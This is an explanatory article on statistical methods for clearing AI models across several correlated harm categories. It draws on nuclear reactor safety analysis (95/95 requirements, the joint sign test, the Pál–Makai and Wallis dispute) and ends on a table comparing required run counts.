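# Testing several correlated harms jointly in AI safety evaluations: when separate category tests give false clearances

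## What can it mean to clear a model on several harms at once?

In a safety evaluation, people or programs give an AI model a set of prompts or tasks and score what it does. Before releasing a model, developers usually test for several kinds of harm, such as self-harm advice, hate speech, help with violence, and deception, and score each one separately. Someone then has to turn the scores into one decision. The obvious way is to set a limit for each score and clear the model if no score exceeds its limit.

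Whether that is sound depends on which of several things "clear" means. To tell them apart, suppose a model answers ten prompts and a judge marks each answer pass or fail on three harm categories (kinds of harm or unsafe behaviour).

| Response | Self-harm advice | Hate | Violence | Fails on any harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 2 | pass | fail | pass | yes |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | no |
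| 4 | pass | pass | fail | yes |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 6 | fail | fail | pass | yes |
| 7 | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 8 | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 9 | fail | pass | fail | yes |
| 10 | pass | pass | pass | no |

A unit is whatever the judge scores once. Here it is a response, but elsewhere it may be a conversation, an agent run or a whole model. Each column gives a category rate, the share of units that fail on that harm, and all three category rates here are 20%. The rows give the any-harm rate, the share of units that fail on at least one harm. This is 40%, because responses 2, 4, 6 and 9 fail. The joint pass rate is the share that pass on every harm, which is the other 60%. The three category rates alone don't determine the any-harm rate, because it also depends on how the failures overlap. Responses 6 and 9 each fail on two harms, so the six failures fall on four responses.

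In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), trained annotators labeled 1,250 chatbot responses for four harms. They found 37 responses harmful for hate (3.0%), 18 for self-harm (1.4%), 58 for sexual content (4.6%) and 33 for violence (2.6%), while 141 (11.3%) were harmful in at least one category. The four category counts add up to 146, so at most five responses were harmful in more than one category, and the any-harm rate is very nearly the sum of the category rates.

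Those figures also depend on which responses count as a "fail". Hu and colleagues counted everything above "safe" as harmful. Of the 141 harmful responses, 95 reached only the lowest of three harmful levels and 7 reached the highest. If only the highest level counted as a fail, the any-harm rate would be 0.6%.

### Three claims a clearance can make

For now, we assume the ten responses are everything the model will ever produce, so the rates are exact. Before the test, the evaluator set a limit, the highest rate the requirement allows.

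The each-category claim is that every category rate is below its own limit. If each limit is 25%, the model in the table satisfies it. The any-harm claim is that the any-harm rate is below one overall limit. If that limit is 30%, the same model fails, at 40%. It can go the other way too. With a limit of 10% for self-harm advice and an overall limit of 50%, the model satisfies the any-harm claim and fails the each-category claim. (The any-harm rate can never be lower than the highest category rate. So an overall limit no higher than the strictest category limit would rule this second case out.)

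The no-decline claim is that a new model is not less safe than a reference model, usually the one already in use. A model can satisfy it and still be far over every limit if the reference model was as bad or worse. The claim is also incomplete unless it specifies which rate must not get worse. For example, an older model that failed only on responses 1 and 2, with all three harms each time, would have the same 20% category rates as the new model, but its any-harm rate would also be 20%, half the new model's.

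*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, makes a similar distinction for trials that measure several outcomes. With co-primary endpoints, a drug must show an effect on every outcome, which resembles the each-category claim. A composite endpoint combines outcomes into a single measure, which resembles the any-harm claim. The guidance warns that a composite can come out favourable even when the drug has an adverse effect on an important component, just as the model above has an acceptable any-harm rate but gives too much self-harm advice.

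A false clearance is a decision that a model meets a stated safety requirement when it does not. A false refusal is a decision to withhold clearance from a model that does meet the requirement. Whether a decision is either kind of error therefore depends on what the requirement is.

| Claim | False clearance | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Each-category | The evaluator clears the model although at least one category rate is at or over its limit | The evaluator refuses the model although every category rate is below its limit |
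| Any-harm | The evaluator clears the model although the any-harm rate is at or over the overall limit | The evaluator refuses the model although the any-harm rate is below the overall limit |
| No-decline | The evaluator clears the new model although it is less safe than the reference by more than the agreed tolerance | The evaluator refuses the new model although any loss of safety is within the tolerance |

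An evaluator can wrongly clear a model because the sample happens to look better than the model is. An evaluator can also wrongly clear a model by testing one claim and announcing another, for instance by checking three category rates and then telling the public that harmful answers of any kind are rare. A larger sample makes the first error less likely but does not prevent the second, which can occur even when every rate is known exactly, as in the table.

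### What a sample can support

An evaluator sees only a sample of a model's responses and has to infer the true failure rate from it. The standard tool is the one-sided binomial confidence bound, which assumes that each unit fails independently with the same unknown probability p. For any value of p, one can compute the chance of seeing no more failures than the test produced. This chance falls as p rises, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%.

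The chance that N units all pass is (1 − p)^N. If there are no failures, setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/N). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest.

Solving the formula for N gives the sample size that a limit requires. For a limit of 5%, N must be at least 59. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, the nuclear-safety paper behind the warning against separate tests, get 58.4, round it down to 58, and note that engineers use 59. A limit of 1% requires 299 units and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995, as Kaur (2026) calculates for AI safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The limit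 is approximately 3/N, so no failures in 300 units supports a rate below about 1%.

The 95% describes the procedure. If a model's true failure rate is 5% or more, fewer than one test in twenty will show 59 clean units. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model is below the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible it was, before the test, that the model was safe.

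A rule that allows no failures guards well against false clearance but often rejects good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, gets through 59 units without a failure only 55% of the time, so the evaluator would refuse it in nearly half of all tests. Planning for a larger sample helps. By Pál and Makai's figures, 93 units with at most one failure give the same protection at the 5% limit, and the 1% model passes that test about 76% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the rule before the test, because extending it to 93 units only after seeing a failure in the first 59 gives the model a second chance that the 95% confidence level does not account for.

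The bound works for any yes-or-no score, so it applies to an any-harm rate as well as a category rate. With Hu and colleagues' counts, the upper bound is about 5.7% for sexual content, the worst of the four categories, and about 12.9% for any harm. An evaluator with limits of 6% per category and 10% overall would therefore find support for the each-category claim but not for the any-harm claim. These bounds are not an assessment of any product, because the responses came from two different models and the annotators wrote the prompts to cover all levels of severity.

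Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one of them will tend to fail on the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 299 prompts provide about as much information as 157 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, but positive correlation certainly reduces the effective sample size. By the same reasoning, a red-teamer who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial.

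### When a test finds nothing wrong

"We saw no failures" describes only the sample. It clears the model only if the upper bound it supports on the failure rate is below a set limit, and for rare harms the bound is often too high. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures supports a failure rate below 0.57%. If the limit is 0.1%, Kaur calculates that a model failing at exactly that rate would still produce a clean run 59% of the time, so a clean run is hardly any evidence that the model's rate is below the limit.

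The bound also covers only the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur points out that, without some assumption linking test prompts to real use, a clean result puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. Developers acknowledge both problems. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI concedes of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also explains there that its main benchmarks for each safety category use deliberately difficult conversations, so the error rates do not represent average traffic.

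The no-decline claim is open to a similar mistake. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor on image inputs, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". The card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has a similar sentence about most of its categories. In the table beside it, OpenAI gives all the earlier models a score of 1.000 on extremism and GPT-5.5 a score of 0.925. Suppose, for illustration, that the extremism set held 40 conversations. Then 0.925 would mean three failures where an earlier model had none. That difference would not be significant on a standard test (p is about 0.24), yet three failures in 40 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18%. The lack of significance would reflect the small sample and would not be evidence that the models are equally safe.

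*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how much the two readings differ. It compares two rules for replacing an old model with a new one, given a tolerance for how much worse the new one may score. The "no detected harm" rule releases the new model unless the data show that it is worse than the tolerance allows. A non-inferiority test releases it only if the data show that it is within the tolerance. In the paper's worked example, the new model is truly 0.20 worse, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The "no detected harm" rule releases this model 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Noisier measurement makes the "no detected harm" rule easier to pass, so the rule gives evaluators a reason to test less.

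Testing several categories makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues simulated upgrades scored on up to 32 slices (a slice is any part of the test that matters on its own, such as a language or a task), with 512 examples in each and exactly one slice slightly past its tolerance. The "no detected harm" rule released the harmful model in 92.7% of trials with one slice and 99.7% with 32. The rate rose because the rule included a multiplicity correction, which required stronger evidence of harm on each slice to avoid false alarms across many slices. A non-inferiority test that every slice had to pass released the harmful model in 2.6% of trials, within its 5% target. However, this test can also refuse safe upgrades. On a small public digit-recognition task, the procedure kept the old model every time because there were too few data to certify anything.

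So a no-decline claim needs a tolerance, which the evaluator has to set before seeing the results, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises engineers and computer scientists. In AI safety, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests whether scaffolds, the software that wraps a model and organises its work, change the model's scores on safety benchmarks. It sets a margin of two percentage points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Only 4 of 12 scaffold-benchmark comparisons qualified as equivalent. One scaffold's overall effect was statistically significant but still within the margin, so a significant difference can be compatible with a no-decline claim, just as a non-significant one is not enough to establish it.

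### Two ways to collect the scores

The scoring design determines which claims an evaluator can test. In one design, a judge scores every unit on every harm, as in the ten-row table and in Hu and colleagues' work. In the other, each harm has its own prompt set, and the judge scores each response only on the harm its prompt targets. The Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge that Kaur describes, has this second layout, with 300 questions in each of seven categories.

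Separate prompt sets suit the each-category claim. Three hundred clean units in a category are just enough to support a rate below 1% there. But in the ten-row table, this design would leave one mark and two blanks in every row, so the evaluator would have no joint distribution, meaning no record of how often each combination of passes and failures occurs in the same response. Without it, the evaluator can't calculate the any-harm rate or the joint pass rate. Pooling the sets doesn't help, because the pooled figure is the share of responses that failed on the one harm each was checked for.

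The blanks can hide real failures. In Hu and colleagues' data, 14 of the 33 responses harmful for violence answered prompts with no violent content, and 6 of the 18 harmful for self-harm answered prompts with no self-harm content. A violence test made only of violent prompts would have missed those 14. The category rate also means something different in each design. Among the 106 prompts that contained self-harm content, 11.3% of responses were harmful in that category, compared with 1.4% across all 1,250. Both are correct self-harm rates, but with a 5% limit the model would fail on the first and pass on the second.

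## Where does the warning against separate tests come from?

The warning comes from nuclear engineering. To show that a reactor would survive an accident, analysts simulate the accident many times, and each run gives a value for every quantity that the law limits. So they have the joint distribution, which an AI evaluator who uses separate prompt sets lacks. But the law did not make clear whether the reactor had to satisfy each limit separately or all of them together.

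### Legal limits on a simulated accident

The accident is a loss of coolant. When a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the fuel heats up, and an emergency system has to flood the core before the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, turns brittle and breaks. Engineers judge the outcome mainly by three quantities, listed in *Industry Application Emergency Core Cooling System Cladding Acceptance Criteria Early Demonstration* (Szilard, Frepoli and colleagues, 2015): the peak temperature of the cladding, its oxidation at the worst spot, and the oxidation across the whole core. US rules set a limit for each, such as 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) for the temperature. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the limits on temperature and local oxidation help keep the cladding ductile. Hotter cladding oxidises faster, so the three quantities tend to rise together.

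Analysts used to handle uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions. *Approach and Methods to Evaluate the Uncertainty in System Thermalhydraulic Calculations* (D'Auria, 2004) gives an example in which they calculated the flow of coolant out of a break with a model known to overestimate it, then multiplied the result by a factor greater than one. If the reactor still stayed within its limits, it would presumably do so in a real accident. Pál and Makai give two reasons to doubt this in their 2002 preprint. The physics is nonlinear, so analysts often can't tell in advance which case is worse. Also, two simplifications that are each pessimistic alone may not be pessimistic together.

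The alternative is a "best estimate" analysis, in which analysts simulate the accident as realistically as they can and then estimate the uncertainty in the results. *The State-of-the-Art Theory and Applications of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainty Methods* (Prosek and Mavko, 2007) reports that interest in this approach grew after the US approved a revised rule in 1988. The new rule allowed analysts to use realistic simulations if they showed "with a high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits.

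*Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, identifies three gaps in that rule. The rule gave no figure for the probability, did not make clear whether the probability applied to each limit or to all of them jointly, and did not address the uncertainty from making only a limited number of runs. A 1989 NRC guide set the figure at 95% but barely addressed the uncertainty from limited runs.

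### The 95/95 requirement

A reactor simulation can have about 100,000 inputs. D'Auria describes the approach of the German safety company GRS, in which experts pick the hundred or so uncertain inputs that matter most. They give each one a probability distribution that expresses how well they know its value. The computer then draws a random value for each of these inputs from its distribution, runs the simulation, and repeats this until there are enough runs.

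The number of runs needed depends on the requirement, which is usually 95/95. This means the analyst must show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay within the limit. Mendizábal Sanz stresses that the default assumption should be that the reactor does not meet the criterion, so the analyst has to prove that it does, as in a non-inferiority test. For a single output, 95/95 is the zero-failure rule with a maximum failure rate of 5%. The analyst makes 59 runs and checks that the highest temperature is below the limit. The number of runs does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs.

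A reactor can meet this requirement and still have dangerous states. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, imagined a device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of them unsafe. They drew 59 states at random, repeated this 100 times, and found no unsafe state in 55 of the 100. With 458 draws per attempt, they missed the unsafe states only once. They call the conclusion that the device is safe false, but it is correct under a 5% limit, because only 1% of the states are unsafe. They are in effect objecting that a 5% limit is too loose, which no choice of statistical test can fix.

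### The joint sign test

Pál and Makai, who worked at the KFKI Atomic Energy Research Institute in Budapest, wrote the 2002 preprint after someone remarked that a limited number of runs is enough to establish safety. They also had worrying results from ATHLET, a widely used reactor simulation. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) reports that seemingly minor inputs, such as the roughness of a wall or the number of bubbles per unit volume, could change the calculated water levels considerably.

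Guba, Makai and Pál (2003) published the work in a journal as *Statistical aspects of best estimate method—I*, which derives the number of runs analysts need when several outputs depend on one another. Wallis (2003) commented on it in the same journal, in *Contribution to the paper 'Statistical aspects of best estimate method-1'*, and Pál and Makai later cited that comment as an example of misinterpreted statistics. They also objected to an earlier GRS report, saying its run numbers for several outputs were correct only if the outputs were independent.

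Their method treats the simulation as a black box, using only its list of inputs and list of outputs. The same inputs always give the same outputs, so the outputs vary between runs only because the inputs do.

Pál and Makai arrange the results of N runs in a "sample matrix", with a row for each output and a column for each run. It is like the table of ten chatbot responses with the rows and columns swapped, and with measurements in place of passes and fails. The columns are independent of each other because the computer draws fresh inputs for every run, but the entries within a column may well depend on each other because they come from the same simulated accident.

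The joint sign test reduces this matrix to one number. The analyst first replaces each entry with a pass indicator, which is 1 if the output is below its limit and 0 if it is above. (Only the sign of the difference between the limit and the output matters, hence the name.) The next step is to multiply the indicators within each run. The product is 1 if the run stays within every limit and 0 if it crosses even one. Finally, the analyst adds up the products over all the runs. For two outputs y₁ and y₂ with limits U₁ and U₂, the total is

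z = Σₖ Δ(U₁ − y₁ₖ) × Δ(U₂ − y₂ₖ)

where k numbers the runs, and Δ is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. With more outputs, there are more factors to multiply.

Because the runs are independent, z has a binomial distribution whose success probability is the joint pass rate. The evaluator can therefore calculate a lower confidence bound for the joint pass rate, as for any single pass rate. For the ten chatbot responses, the products add up to 6. If those responses were a random sample, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the model's joint pass rate is at least 30%.

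This method doesn't require the analyst to know how the outputs are distributed or how strongly they are correlated. The number of runs needed also doesn't grow with the number of outputs. If no run fails, 59 runs support a joint pass rate of 95% whether there are three limits or thirty. A technique in Mendizábal Sanz's book shows why. The analyst divides each output by its limit and keeps only the largest ratio from each run. The run is within every limit exactly when that ratio is below 1, so the analyst only has to test one quantity.

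The sign test is simple, but it counts a run that peaks just below the temperature limit the same as one that stays far below it. Like a test of a single rate, it also rejects many good systems unless the sample is large. Pál and Makai call the exact binomial bound "very conservative" because its real confidence level can be well above the stated 95%. They still came to prefer the sign test to tolerance limits, which they thought varied too much from one sample to the next.

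In the 2002 preprint, Pál and Makai also suggest a stricter standard, writing that analysts could hardly declare a system safe if even one run crossed a limit. Under that standard, separate and joint tests on the same runs would always agree, because a run that fails on any output also fails jointly. The two kinds of test can disagree only when the rule tolerates some failures.

### Two simulated samples

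To show what can go wrong with separate tests, Pál and Makai simulated two samples of 100 runs. Each run has two outputs, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an output passes if it lies between −2 and 2. The correlation between the outputs is 0.1 in one sample and 0.7 in the other. The table gives the number of failures, followed by the 95% lower bound on the pass rate.

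| Sample | Output 1 | Output 2 | Both outputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.1 | 2 failures, 0.938 | 2 failures, 0.938 | 4 failures, 0.911 |
| Correlation 0.7, in the 2013 paper | 1 failure, 0.953 | 1 failure, 0.953 | 2 failures, 0.938 |
| Correlation 0.7, in the 2002 preprint | 1 failure, 0.953 | 2 failures, 0.938 | 2 failures, 0.938 |

Suppose the requirement is a pass rate of 0.95. In the 2013 version of the high-correlation sample, each output alone meets it, with a bound of 0.953. The two together do not, because their failures fell in different runs, which lowers the joint bound to 0.938. An analyst who saw only the separate bounds might well declare the whole system safe. Pál and Makai conclude that the separate bounds, "however favorable", are no basis for judging safety.

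The other two rows are weaker illustrations. In the low-correlation sample, both separate bounds are below 0.95, so the system would fail separate tests too. It would also fail them in the 2002 version of the high-correlation sample, where the second output fails twice. There the joint bound is no lower than the second output's own bound, so the joint test adds nothing to that output's separate test. The 2005 paper doesn't settle which counts are right, because Pál and Makai repeat the 2002 bounds but write that only one run was outside the acceptance range, which doesn't fit those bounds. Only the 2013 version of the example therefore has a system that passes separate tests and fails the joint one.

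Because the data are simulated, we can also check the verdicts against the true probabilities. Each output lies between −2 and 2 in 95.4% of runs, so each meets the 0.95 requirement. Both outputs lie in that range in about 91.1% of runs at a correlation of 0.1 and 92.4% at 0.7, so the pair does not meet the requirement. Passing each output would be correct if the claim is about each output separately. It would be a false clearance only if the analyst then concludes that at least 95% of runs are safe on both.

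But the reported counts of four joint failures at a correlation of 0.1 and two at 0.7 are surprisingly low for that acceptance range, which should produce about nine and eight. In the high-correlation sample, the joint lower bound of 0.938 is above the true value of 0.924. A 95% bound can exceed the true value in up to one sample in twenty, so this may just be bad luck. The counts would fit better if Pál and Makai had applied only the upper limit of 2, as in their formulas. In that case the true joint pass rate at a correlation of 0.7 would be 96.2%, and refusing the system would be a false refusal. The sample illustrates how the two kinds of test can disagree, but which of them was right depends on whether the lower limit was also applied, which the papers leave uncertain.

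Pál and Makai draw a two-step procedure from the example and repeat it in all three papers. The analyst should first test whether the outputs depend on each other. If they do, the analyst should bound the joint pass rate. Bounding each pass rate separately is acceptable only if the outputs are independent. Makai and Pál (2006), in *Best estimate method and safety analysis II*, supply tests for the first step, which also distinguish linear from nonlinear relationships, and apply them to ATHLET results. The procedure assumes that separate tests mislead because the outputs are dependent, but in their own example the gap between the separate and joint bounds is wider in the sample with the weaker correlation.

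### What regulators and vendors adopted

The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004) explains the case for approving ASTRUM, a best-estimate method from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. Westinghouse's older method sampled from a simpler mathematical model fitted to the simulation, whereas ASTRUM runs the simulation itself. For each run, the computer draws the type of break (a pipe severed completely or split open, with equal probability), the size of any split and many other inputs, then simulates the whole accident. Every run gives peak temperature, local oxidation and core-wide oxidation together.

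Westinghouse makes 124 such runs, and the NRC accepted that this demonstrates compliance with all three limits at the 95/95 level. For a single quantity, 59 runs would have been enough. The number 124 comes from Pál and Makai's formula for a tolerance region with three outputs, which is a region computed from the sample that contains at least 95% of possible runs with 95% confidence. The formula holds however strongly the outputs depend on each other, so there is no need to test for dependence first.

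The NRC thus accepted enough runs for a joint claim, although Westinghouse did not use the joint sign test to make that claim. The two methods need different numbers of runs because the sign test only counts runs that stay within fixed limits, while a tolerance region also estimates how high each output can go. If all 124 runs stayed within the limits, the sign test would support a joint pass rate of 97.6%.

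NRC staff judged that a probability higher than 95% was not necessary for a safe design, because the method applies only to large pipe breaks and the analysis already assumes that a further piece of equipment fails. The remaining 5% is therefore a share of simulated severe accidents, which should themselves be very rare. It does not measure how often a reactor in ordinary operation would exceed its limits.

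Best-estimate methods are still in use. Westinghouse (2024) describes its later method, FULL SPECTRUM LOCA, as a best-estimate method licensed to show compliance with the same US rule. The NRC has since reviewed a safety case that uses a version adapted for fuel that stays in the reactor longer.

Mendizábal Sanz, writing from the regulator's side, considers it safer to require the joint claim than each separate claim at the same level. A reactor that meets all the limits jointly at 95/95 also meets each of them at 95/95, but one that meets each limit separately may not meet them all jointly at that level. His argument relies only on the joint pass rate being no higher than any single pass rate, so it doesn't assume that the outputs are correlated.

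He also proves that separate tests are sufficient for the joint claim if each test is strict enough. For example, if each of three outputs crosses its limit in at most 1.67% of runs, then at most 5% of runs can cross any limit, even if the failures never overlap. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the analyst can also divide the 5% chance of error equally among the three tests. Each output then needs 244 runs without a failure. The analyst can use the same 244 runs for all three outputs, but that is still about four times the 59 that the joint sign test needs to support the same claim.

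## Is correlation what makes separate tests misleading?

For given category rates, the more the failures overlap, the lower the any-harm rate. Separate tests are therefore least dangerous when the same responses tend to fail on several harms at once. In their 2002 preprint, Pál and Makai explain that a system can pass on each output and still not be safe on both together because the outputs "are not independent". Applied to AI, this explanation would wrongly imply that separate tests are most dangerous when failures overlap.

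### How far apart the rates can be

Suppose an evaluator knows every category rate exactly and wants to know the any-harm rate. Every unit that fails on the worst category fails on at least one harm, so the any-harm rate can't be lower than the highest category rate. Adding up the category rates counts every failing unit at least once, and counts a unit that fails on three harms three times, so the any-harm rate can't be higher than the sum. For k categories with rates p₁ to pₖ,

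max(p₁, …, pₖ) ≤ any-harm rate ≤ p₁ + … + pₖ

The any-harm rate can be as low as the highest single-category rate or as high as the sum of the category rates, as long as that sum is no more than 100%. With ten categories at 1% each, the any-harm rate is 1% if the same units fail in every category and 10% if no unit fails in more than one. If the failures are independent, the joint pass rate is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the any-harm rate is 9.6%, which is nearly the worst case.

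For two harms there is an exact formula. If each has failure rate p and the correlation between the two pass-or-fail scores is ρ, the share of units that fail on both is p² + ρp(1 − p). Subtracting this overlap from the sum gives

any-harm rate = 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p)

If the failure rate p is 1% for each of two harms, the any-harm rate is 1.99% at zero correlation, about 1.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 1% at a correlation of 1. Negative correlation can barely raise this rate, because failures this rare almost never coincide even when they are independent. The lowest possible correlation is about −0.01, where no unit fails on both harms and the any-harm rate is 2%.

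With ten harms, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the any-harm rate, so an example must also specify how failures occur. Suppose some prompts get past the model's safety training. On those prompts, the model fails on each harm independently with the same probability, and on all other prompts it never fails. Every category rate in the table is 1%, but the share of prompts in which the failures are concentrated varies.

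| Share of prompts that get through | Chance of failing on each harm there | Correlation between any two harms | Any-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 6.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.19 | 4.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 1 | 1.0% |

An evaluator who has only the category rates would see the same ten figures in every row. If the requirement is an any-harm rate below 5%, clearing the model would be a mistake in the top two rows and correct in the other three. Even a correlation of 0.09, which an evaluator could easily miss in a small sample, lowers the any-harm rate by about a third.

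The same holds when the evaluator must estimate the rates. Suppose the evaluator tests 300 units and accepts a category if at most eight fail, which supports a category rate below 5%. A model that fails independently in each of ten categories, at a rate of 1% each, passes all ten tests about 96% of the time. Announcing that fewer than 5% of its responses are harmful in any way would then be a false clearance, because the true figure is 9.6%. If the ten kinds of failure always coincide, the model passes all ten tests slightly more often, and the announcement is true.

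Adding categories widens the gap. If failures are independent and each category has a 1% failure rate, the any-harm rate is 3% for three categories and 26% for thirty. A developer who splits one broad harm into several narrower ones and keeps the same limit for each therefore allows a higher any-harm rate, even though the test looks more thorough.

### The reactor samples again

In the 2013 version of Pál and Makai's example, no run in either sample failed on both outputs, so the joint counts were as high as the separate counts allow. If the two failures in the high-correlation sample had fallen in the same run, the joint bound would have been 0.953, the same as the separate bounds, and the system would have passed. A strong correlation makes failures more likely to fall in the same run, so the joint test was stricter despite the correlation, because the failures happened to fall in different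 runs.

The preprint also contains a simulation that points to the same conclusion, although Pál and Makai ran it to compare known with unknown distributions. They took two normally distributed outputs and drew a box extending 2.5 estimated standard deviations to each side of zero on both. For four sample sizes and four required shares, they estimated how often such a box contains at least the required share of all possible runs. In all sixteen cases, it did so more often at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1. With 100 runs and a required share of 97%, for example, the rate was 85% at the higher correlation and 63% at the lower one.

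Pál and Makai support their warning by pointing out that the lower bound on the joint pass rate can't be higher than the smaller of the two separate bounds. This is also true of independent outputs, so it counts against the other half of their advice, that separate bounds are acceptable when the outputs are independent. If two independent outputs each stay within their limit in 95% of runs, both do so in only 90.25% of runs. For ten such outputs, the figure is about 60%.

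If the outputs are independent, the joint pass rate is the product of the separate pass rates, so an analyst can calculate it without observing two outputs in the same run. That would be a good reason to treat independent outputs differently, but the two-step procedure does not include the multiplication. An analyst who finds that the outputs are independent, bounds each pass rate and stops there has not bounded the joint pass rate at the required level.

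Mendizábal Sanz requires stricter separate tests even for independent outputs, and independence only slightly reduces the number of clean runs needed. For three outputs, the requirement falls from 244 clean runs per output to 239 if the outputs are independent and the analyst tests them independently. For ten outputs, it falls from 1,058 to 1,029.

He also distinguishes two kinds of dependence, and the difference matters for AI. Two quantities are intrinsically dependent if one causes the other or both have a common cause, as with the temperature and oxidation of the cladding. The second kind is statistical dependence between the numbers in a dataset, which is a property of the sampling. If the analyst takes temperatures from one batch of runs and oxidation from another, independently drawn batch, the two sets of numbers are statistically independent, even if the quantities are closely connected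 physically.

An AI evaluator with a separate prompt set for each harm is in the second situation. The evaluator has no pairs of scores from the same response, so they cannot carry out Pál and Makai's first step, the test for dependence. Pairing the scores at random would make the harms look independent even if the model nearly always fails on them together. The evaluator would then conclude from the two-step procedure that separate bounds are good enough.

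### When every category has to pass its own test

All this concerns the any-harm claim. Separate tests are appropriate for the each-category claim, and the evaluator doesn't need to know anything about dependence.

Suppose the evaluator tests each category so that a category at or over its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, and clears the model only if every category passes. A clearance is false if at least one category is at or over its limit. That category must pass for the model to be cleared, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance of a false clearance is therefore at most 5%, however many categories there are and however their failures depend on each other.

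Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. Roger Berger applied it in 1982 to acceptance sampling, in which a buyer tests a batch of goods on several qualities and accepts it only if it meets the standard on every one. The ten tests need no multiplicity correction because a model must pass all of them, so adding tests makes a lucky clearance less likely. A correction is necessary when one success among many tests would be enough to support the claim, since each added test is then another chance of a lucky success. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests would only make the evaluator refuse more good models.

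Correlation can raise the chance of a false clearance, as Pál and Makai feared, but only up to the 5% that the evaluator has already accepted. Suppose there are ten categories with a limit of 5% each, and the evaluator requires 59 units without a failure in any category. If all ten rates are exactly 5% and the failures always coincide, the evaluator wrongly clears the model 4.8% of the time. If the failures are independent, this practically never happens, because ten unlikely results would have to occur together. However, a model with one category at its limit and nine perfect ones is also cleared 4.8% of the time, without any correlation.

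Requiring a model to pass every test leads to more false refusals. If a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing all ten, it needs about a 99% chance on each. The next table gives the sample sizes and numbers of failures allowed that achieve this for a model whose failure rate is 1% in all ten categories, when the limit is 5%. These values follow Pál and Makai's 2002 tables, with 59 in place of their 58.

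| Units tested per category | Failures allowed | Chance of passing one category | Chance of passing all ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 7% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% | 49% |
| 234 | 6 | 99% | 91% |

With 59 units per category, the evaluator would almost never clear this model. Using about four times as many units solves the problem. Correlation also helps if the evaluator scores the same units on all ten harms. If the failures always coincide, the chance of passing all ten tests is the same as the chance of passing one. With separate prompt sets, the test results are independent even if the harms are correlated, so correlation doesn't help.

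The principle covers the decision to clear the model, but it doesn't give 95% confidence that ten separate bounds are all correct. If an evaluator publishes a 95% upper bound for each of ten categories and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one true rate is above its bound can be as high as 40%. The dispute that followed Pál and Makai's work also depends partly on whether an analyst needs a single decision or a set of figures that are all correct together.

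### The dispute over the reactor rule

After Wallis commented on the original journal article, Makai and Pál (2003) responded in the same volume with *Reply to contribution of Graham B. Wallis*. A year later, in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, Nutt and Wallis (2004) interpreted the US rule as setting a separate criterion for each output. On this reading, at least 95% of runs must stay below the temperature limit and at least 95% must stay below the oxidation limit, but not necessarily the same runs.

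Nutt and Wallis then ask how many runs it takes for the highest value of each output to be a safe upper estimate. They want the probability that, for every output, the highest value in N runs exceeds that output's 95th percentile. They call this "bracketing" and contrast it with "coverage", the approach behind Pál and Makai's tolerance region. Under coverage, the region has to contain 95% of all possible runs on every output at once.

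For one output, the probability that all N values fall below the 95% point is 0.95ᴺ. For two outputs, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most 2 × 0.95ᴺ, by the same addition that limits the any-harm rate. This bound drops below 5% at 72 runs, so bracketing needs 72 runs for two outputs, and by the same calculation 80 for three. The table compares these run counts with those of the other two methods, all at the 95/95 level.

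| Number of outputs | Testing against fixed limits, no failures | Bracketing, any dependence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 59 | 72 | 93 |
| 3 | 59 | 80 | 124 |

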